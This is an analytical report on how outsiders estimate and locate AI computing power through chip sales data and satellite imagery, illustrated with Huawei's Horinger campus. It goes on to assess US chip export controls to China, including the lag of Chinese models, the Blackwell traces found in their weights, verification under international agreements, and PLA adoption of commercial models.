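Outsiders can estimate computing power without government documents. AI chips come from a few makers that report their sales, so researchers can count the chips sold and subtract those they can trace to owners. This gives a total but doesn't show where the chips are. Researchers can also look for the buildings that house the chips, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling, though they then have to infer what is inside.

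### Counting chips from sales

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from chipmakers' revenue. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from a chip model by its average price to estimate how many were sold. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Epoch AI then checks these shares against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales from about 11 percent to 13 percent, because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia's products during an AI building boom.

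Koopmanschap and Barten cite a total of 20.2 million chips from this work (15.7 million traced to named companies, 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million to others). The total is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI measures ownership in this unit, according to its *FAQ*, by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a B300 counts as about 2.5.

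The Chinese figure of 1.12 million confirms that the unit is H100-equivalents rather than chips, since Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips by March 2026. Huawei's 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, at 0.76 H100-equivalents each, come to about 690,000, and Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's official sales to China adds 400,000. The total of 1.09 million is close to the listed figure, although the Huawei count runs to a slightly later date and leaves out an older model.

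The same method shows that the "named owners" are seven American companies and that the figures describe the end of 2025. At that time, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, or 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000 and the cloud company CoreWeave about 850,000, which brings the total to about 15.7 million.

They are therefore nearly a year old. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would have reached about 60 million by early December 2026. The shares may also have changed, but Epoch AI has published no newer breakdown by owner.

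### What the remainder contains

Most of the computing power in the 3.36 million figure probably belongs to well-known owners, but Epoch AI has no full list of them. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own machines, government-backed projects outside the United States, and scientific bodies such as the American national laboratories. Tesla is in this group, even though it told investors in 2025 that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training.

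The remainder also includes the errors in every other figure. If the seven companies owned 83 percent of the total instead of 78, the "other" category would be a million H100-equivalents smaller. Timing adds more uncertainty, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not run in a data centre until months later.

Some of the remainder consists of chips whose owners want to avoid attention. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It leaves smuggled chips out of its main figure for China and assumes that none came from the sales it credits to the largest American buyers, so nearly all of them must be in the "other" category. They could make up between a tenth and almost half of that category. Adding them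 to the main figure gives Chinese owners between 1.4 million and 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding any compute they rented abroad.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of what Epoch AI left unassigned. They suggest that about a million chips would remain untraced, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is weak because it assumes that traced chips are all where people think they are. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, and even a well-known company could have a site that nobody knows about. The physical evidence is more restrictive, because a million H100-equivalents in one place would draw roughly a gigawatt, only slightly less than the largest AI data centre in the world.

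### Measuring a data centre from above

Most searches for a site begin with text. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, its researchers start with company announcements, news, databases and social media, then turn to satellite images. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

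An AI data centre usually differs from a factory or warehouse in having large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation all at one site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a similar building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Analysts can recognise the main features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres, but they need about 30 centimetres per pixel to count the fans on a cooling unit.

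The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates the power available to the computing equipment, called IT power:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

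The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to about 212 megawatts.

Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and it noticed the error only because the figure was absurd for a building of that size.

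Permits help researchers catch such mistakes. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American builders need a permit that lists the number and power of the generators they will install. Many other countries do not publish such documents, so researchers rely more on images there.

Estimating a site's chips from its power requires another assumption, about which model the site uses. Researchers sometimes know the model, but usually Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. The two methods are therefore not independent. If the sales data are wrong about which chips a company bought, the estimates for its buildings will be wrong too.

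### The smallest site a satellite search can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so this much cooling equipment on a small building stands out. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel.

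The limit rests on one study from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to locate the boundary precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a more determined search, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. A high success rate on known data centres also does not show how often the program raises false alarms, which matter a great deal in a search of a whole country.

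Converting power into a number of chips is even less precise, because chips differ in how much power they need. By Epoch AI's figures, 10 megawatts of IT power would run about 6,800 H100s. The same power would supply around 12,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s, but only about 4,800 if they were the Huawei chips that Epoch believes are at Horinger, a site in northern China. Satellites detect power and cooling, so as chips become more efficient, more compute can fit below the detection limit.

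A second way to find undeclared data centres is to search electricity records. Data centres run day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power after dark. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. In a 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An investigator could check the sites above 10 megawatts by hand, but checking all those above 0.1 megawatts would be a huge job. Either search requires records that only the local power company holds.

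The 758 H100s that trigger the American rule on remote access would draw about 1.1 megawatts, a ninth of the detection limit. (Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of a kilowatt per chip gives 0.76 megawatts.) The main difficulty, however, is that a Chinese company could rent those chips inside a data centre a hundred times as large, and the building would look no different in satellite images.

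### How much of the world's compute has an address

At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Part of the rise comes from a wider search. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total.

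The other half is not hidden either, since Epoch AI's search excludes many older and smaller data centres by design. The search mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and will use at least 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States.

The coverage figure can also be used to check the world total. Epoch AI lists 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If all of them get as much compute per megawatt as the five largest do, they hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. Given the coverage figure, that implies about 37 million installed worldwide, with a range of 22 million to 57 million. The 60 million extrapolated from past growth is above that range. Some of the difference may be chips sold but not yet switched on.

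### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for which they had no permits listing the equipment. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. The researchers excluded the north zone because its roofs have few cooling towers, which led them to conclude that the buildings probably do not house powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the south zone and two in the west.

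A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists signs of operation. In the images, some cooling-tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which indicate that the fans were turning. One building had what looked like water vapour above its towers, and another had cars parked outside. On this evidence, the first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in December.

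The calculation then has four steps:

1. The cooling equipment on the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power.
2. Racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly about 76 percent full, which reduces the figure to about 216 megawatts. The three buildings in operation account for 170 of these.
3. Huawei's sales four months before each building opened suggest which chips went in. The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.
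4. Converted at 0.76 for each 910C and less for each 910B, this comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Their power estimate of 170 megawatts has some independent support. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared it with the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, 230 megawatts. Neither figure shows which chips the buildings hold. If the same three buildings held Nvidia B200s, 170 megawatts would supply about 204,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the estimate, and the roofs would look the same. It is sensible to assume that Huawei's own campus holds Huawei chips, and filling it would take only about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold by March, but the assumption comes from the sales data, not the images.

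ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports local officials' figure of 146,000 petaflops of AI computing power for the Horinger New Area, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages. The figure is given without its numerical precision, so its equivalent in H100s could differ by a factor of two. At 16 bits it would equal about 148,000 H100s, and Huawei would have a little over half of that by Epoch AI's estimate. At 8 bits it would equal 74,000, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. The 16-bit reading is more plausible because China Mobile and two large state banks also have complexes in the area, although the upper end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei would still leave almost nothing for them.

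Epoch AI's headline was that Horinger had about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in early November. Measured against that figure, the confidence interval for Horinger runs from 3 to 13 percent. By late November Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million, which reduced Horinger to 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity although nothing had changed at Horinger.

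The broad conclusion holds despite these uncertainties, because even the top of the range is about an eighth of the early November figure for Colossus 2. But it applies only to the two sites, not to their countries as a whole. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Yet Chinese companies had at least 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 14 times Horinger's current capacity. Most of China's AI compute must be elsewhere, much of it presumably in buildings too small or too ordinary for anyone to have measured.

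### Why a building does not reveal its user

Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, but Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of customer. Officials told the Spanish news agency EFE, in a report carried by ABC Color, that more than 80 percent of the area's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 kilometres away. The city has technology companies, ministries and the headquarters of the armed forces. Observing the roof of the Huawei site would not reveal whether the PLA rented a tenth of it.

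Heat shows at most how hard the machines are working. An analyst cannot tell from heat whether they are running a weapons simulation or a video recommender, and the exchange of data between chips that is typical of a large training run stays inside the building. Capacity can also be a poor guide to actual use. According to ABC Color, the Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that computing centres in China use less than 30 percent of their GPU capacity on average.

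The same problem arises in countries that publish far more. Epoch AI notes that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because AI companies' rental contracts are often secret. Imagery is more useful for identifying the user of a data centre inside a guarded military base, because the location suggests who that is, and least useful for rented compute.

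ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that unless suppliers must identify their customers, the US government cannot know how China is using compute or getting around the controls.

### What an international agreement could add

Several groups have drafted agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems and let outsiders check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals. Although none is designed to enforce American export controls, checking compliance raises the same problem of finding chips that a government has not disclosed.

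Most existing compute would come under supervision through declarations, in which each government would list its sites and chips when it joined. A declaration proves little on its own, but it gives investigators a specific claim to test. A government that keeps an unlisted building full of chips currently breaks no international promise, but finding such a building after a declaration would show that the government had lied, whatever the chips were doing.

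Supplier records are the best test of whether a declaration is complete. Six of the eight proposals include tracking chips from production, and seven include a register of where chips are. If makers' records showed that a country had received 500,000 H100-equivalents and its declared sites held 480,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 20,000. Tracking is feasible because there are few chipmakers, but it works much better for new chips than for the tens of millions already sold, many of which have passed through resellers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking covered every new chip, investigators would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

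How good that search must be depends on the agreement's limits. Three of the proposals limit the speed of a cluster: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The last column of the table converts these limits into the equivalent number of H100s, based on their 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | What happens above the limit | Limit | Approximate H100s |
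|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Ban | 10^20 operations a second | 101,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10^19 operations a second | 10,100 |
| Aguirre | Licence | 10^18 operations a second | 1,010 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 10^17 operations a second | 101 |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 |

A satellite search has a good chance of finding a cluster that breaks Aguirre's ban, and some chance of finding one that breaks the ban in *A Narrow Path*. It is no use for the other three limits. Sixteen H100s is the number a single PLA laboratory asked for in May 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as an agreement's limits get lower, finding hidden capacity would be the first part to fail. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if its owner actively hides it.

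Inspections would provide information that imagery cannot. Seven of the eight proposals provide for on-site inspections, and six allow "challenge inspections" of places that another party suspects. Inside a building, inspectors can identify the chips and compare them with suppliers' records. Some proposals would also let them check what the chips are used for. For example, an operator would declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat part of a run to see whether they got the same result. Measurements of power and network traffic could show whether the machines had been doing something else.

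Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether such checks are technically possible, and set aside law, commerce and sovereignty. For strategic compute, these are likely to be harder problems than the technical ones. A government might let foreigners into a commercial data centre, but it has strong reasons to keep them out of one used to design weapons or break codes. An agreement that exempted military sites would miss the compute that rivals worry about most, but some governments would probably refuse to sign one that included them.

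Whistleblowers can report undeclared computing power without the host government's permission, and five of the proposals would protect them. An engineer who works in a data centre may know who its customers are and what they run, which satellite images and sales records cannot show. But small sites have fewer potential witnesses, and one person's account can be mistaken or malicious. An account is most useful when it includes details investigators can check, such as an address to compare with images or a serial number to look up in the manufacturer's records.

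## What the controls have changed

Any estimate of the export controls' effect depends on a guess about how China's AI industry would have developed without them. That is hard to guess because so much changed at once. Since October 2022 the United States has tightened, suspended and loosened its rules, Beijing has steered buyers towards domestic chips, and Huawei has raised its output. American companies have also bought so many chips that China's share of the world's compute would probably have fallen under any policy.

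Stockpiles also delay the controls' effects. In a report comparing Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted such memory in December 2024. Huawei used much of that stockpile in 2025 and will probably finish it in 2026, so its 2025 output shows little of the memory control's effect.

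### China's share of the world's compute

At the end of 2025, seven American companies held about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, while Chinese companies held at least 1.12 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of another 660,000 in smuggled chips, roughly a third of China's total. On these figures, the seven had almost nine times as much compute as all Chinese owners together, including the smuggled chips.

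*GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about five times as much computing power as China in May 2025, with three-quarters of the total compared with China's 15 percent. It counts computing power by location and uses a database that misses most of the world's capacity, so the figures based on chip sales are probably a better guide.

The ownership figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If the share was already that high at the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, and the seven American companies had six to seven times as much.

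The clearest sign of a direct effect is in Nvidia's sales. Chinese buyers provided about a fifth of its revenue in early 2023, but its licensed Hopper sales to China made up only 2.2 percent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei about 880,000. A fifth of Nvidia's output would be about 4.6 million, more than five times Huawei's expected output.

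That comparison exaggerates the controls' effect on China. American buyers would have raised their share anyway because American investment in AI is so large. *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a figure of $285.9 billion for private investment from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Beijing's own limits on foreign chips also account for some of the fall. But even a twentieth of Nvidia's output would be worth more to Chinese developers than all the AI chips Huawei makes.

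### What Huawei can make

Huawei's production has nearly doubled, from about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to an expected 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down by the memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
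| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, which Huawei will struggle to replace. Half use slow memory, so Huawei markets them for reading users' prompts, which takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic than writing the answers. Only 240,000 combine the better design with memory that China can make itself. Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, compete for the same supply, so their growth comes partly at Huawei's expense.

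Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The main cause is manufacturing. Huawei's foundry, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. SMIC is also slower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes.

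Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its next system will join 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Data travelling between distant chips shares links with other traffic, so the system's speed depends heavily on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

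The gap is much narrower for running models, which depends more on memory bandwidth. At assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components, according to the Russian business magazine Inc. The AI company DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, according to *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* in *The Straits Times*. Those chips would be half of Huawei's expected 950DT production for 2026 and would supply about as much compute as its campus at Horinger.

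Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply to Huawei would raise that share to only 11 percent. These forecasts depend on how fast CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can expand. According to a press report cited by TrendForce, CXMT has already begun small-scale production of a more advanced generation of memory.

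### How far Chinese models trail

The most debated outcome is how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, with estimates ranging from a few weeks to most of a year. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute each run their own tests, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the British findings. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Nathan Lambert gave a looser judgement in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

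Some of these estimates compare "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. They are still relevant to China because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
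| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 |
| British institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| Interconnects | After Kimi K3, July 2026 | Perhaps 3 to 5 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public questions but not to private ones. On the tests DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. Easy tests also hide differences between models. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a private programming test they scored 44 and 78 percent. Stanford's finding that the best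 Chinese and American models are only 2.7 percent apart is therefore weak evidence of how they compare on harder tasks.

CAISI combines its results with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from all the results at once, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

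The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup, so it is less likely to have deliberately picked tests that suited an agenda.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 revived the argument over how far Chinese AI trails American AI. The model beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the blogger TheZvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary,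 unofficial score on Epoch AI's index puts the model exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

Kimi K3's results in hacking tests were much weaker. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the American models took full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Such results are more relevant to concerns about military use than a coding leaderboard is.

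Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot show whether the controls lengthened the lag. The lag has not grown even though American companies' lead in compute has, which Lambert found surprising, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*.

### Doing more with less compute

Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 and scores 137. DeepSeek thus reached a higher score two years later with about a sixth of the compute, an improvement of at least 2.5 times a year.

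A simple model shows how this affects the lag. Suppose that a Chinese developer has 1/*R* of the American leader's compute for a training run, and that both know the same methods. If the compute in leading runs grows *g* times a year, and better methods make each unit of it *a* times as effective each year, then

lag in years = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *a*)

With both *g* and *a* at 2.5, a threefold disadvantage in compute produces a lag of 7 months, and a tenfold disadvantage produces a lag of 15 months. Each doubling of the disadvantage adds four and a half months. If methods improve sixfold a year instead, a tenfold disadvantage produces a lag of 10 months. Controls can therefore cut a country's compute drastically but set its best models back by less than a year.

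China's ninefold disadvantage in total compute would imply a lag of about 14 months, twice the average that Epoch AI measured. Chinese developers may have shortened the lag by putting more of their compute into their leading models, renting more of it abroad or using it more efficiently than Americans do. They may also have learned from American models by "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. McFaul and Bresnick, of CSET, mention reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies have done this.

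If the aim is to deny China a particular military capability, efficiency gains can limit how long the controls work. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 each year, a laboratory that never gets another chip could, in about two and a half years, carry out a training run that would need ten times its computing power today.

### Which chips trained the models

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The United States has not allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell data-centre chips to China. DePue found the traces in the models' published weights:

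1. Before training starts, a program fills the model with random numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed.
2. The chip's processor cores share this work, so the number of cores affects where each random number ends up. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* gives 132 cores for the H100 and H200, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.
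3. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched.
4. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip configuration until he found ones that reproduced the surviving numbers.

The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) describes a further test on real chips, in which a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November, according to Soha.

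The match between these models and Blackwell hardware is therefore well documented, but its implications are less certain. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), DePue's report warns that the traces "do not establish where the chips were located", how the companies got access or whether anyone broke the law. A developer could also generate the first numbers on one machine and train on another, but would have little reason to use a scarce Blackwell system only for that.

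Claims about how the companies got the chips remain unproven. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that an unnamed US official told Reuters DeepSeek had trained on Blackwell chips believed to be in Inner Mongolia. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300s and of using more of them in Thailand. Neither accuser published evidence. The companies could plausibly have rented chips rather than smuggled them. NDTV Profit's *Skirting US Curbs* cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in leased data centres in Southeast Asia in 2025, a practice many companies then considered lawful.

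DePue estimates, with little confidence, that Kimi K3 and V4 Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two or three months of training. Renting 3,000 B200s in one foreign data centre for Chinese customers would exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule ninefold. If Chinese companies trained these models on rented chips, the rule could affect their next models.

Given these findings, the short lag reflects what Chinese companies achieved under leaky controls, and tighter controls could have made it longer. Kimi K3, which critics of the controls cite as proof that China can keep up without American chips, is one of the models with Blackwell traces.

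There is less evidence of training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese companies often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the main training of large models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the Hugging Face website and found that Zhipu AI was the only notable developer to document training on Huawei's chips. Few developers disclose their hardware, so others may train on Huawei's chips without saying so. Soha reports that the delivery company Meituan says it trained a large model entirely on chips of its own design.

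### How commercial models reach the PLA

The PLA may benefit from American chips without buying or using them itself. McFaul and Bresnick argue that private companies, rather than the Chinese government, develop China's best models, that the companies trained many of these models on American-designed chips, and that military units then adopt them. If so, a control that slows DeepSeek also slows the PLA's adoption of AI.

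The evidence comes from PLA tenders. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a network for practising attacks, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent penetration". In August 2025 another unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other tenders were for DeepSeek models to help command a group of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

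These tenders show that PLA units want commercial models, but it is unclear how much the controls slow the military. A unit can get an open-weight model far more easily than a restricted chip, because it can download the model for free and run a small version on a few processors. A unit that needs translation could also download an American model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek trained V3 on Hopper chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China, so the PLA's interest in DeepSeek is better evidence of gaps in the early rules than of the effect of later ones.

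McFaul and Bresnick's argument is stronger for tasks where a slightly better model beats a slightly worse one, such as finding and exploiting software flaws before a rival fixes them. A seven-month lag could matter for those tasks, but it would matter much less for writing reports. Controls also cannot take back a model that a company has already published, so at best they delay the PLA's access to each new generation of models.

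### Slowing China or building up Huawei

Supporters of the controls say they raise China's costs and slow its largest projects, and price evidence supports them. Memory that reaches China through indirect channels typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to TrendForce, and H200 servers have become much more expensive on China's unofficial market. McFaul and Bresnick accept that tighter restrictions may hurt American industry but consider inaction far riskier.

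There is evidence that the controls have also caused delays. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Moonshot's users complained of slow service and that DeepSeek had put off a release because it lacked chips to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

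Jensen Huang and his Silicon Valley allies argue that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei, and President Trump has backed them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* makes the related argument that a blockade meant to stall Chinese AI became a "catalyst" for Chinese chips and models. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Hugging Face hosts many of the models. Nvidia has softened its position since Huang's brief departure and now supports writing the remote-access rule into law.

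The argument about Huawei is weak for the next year or two. Huawei is raising prices because it cannot make enough chips, so another Nvidia H200 sold in China would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace an Ascend. Companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China in six months, more than twice Huawei's output for 2026. Lifting the American controls would not necessarily restore Nvidia's sales, because Beijing has its own reasons to keep foreign chips out.

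Huang's case is stronger over a longer period. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to write software for Huawei's, and they find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, though it is still at an early stage. Scarcity also lets Huawei charge more and spend the money on research. If Chinese memory factories expand as planned, Huawei could have usable software and enough chips by the end of the decade.

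American companies' losses have been modest so far. The H20 ban hurt Nvidia because it had made the chip for China, but the company can sell most of its other chips elsewhere while supply is short. The losses would grow once supply caught up with demand. Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market for AI computing could be worth $96 billion by 2030.

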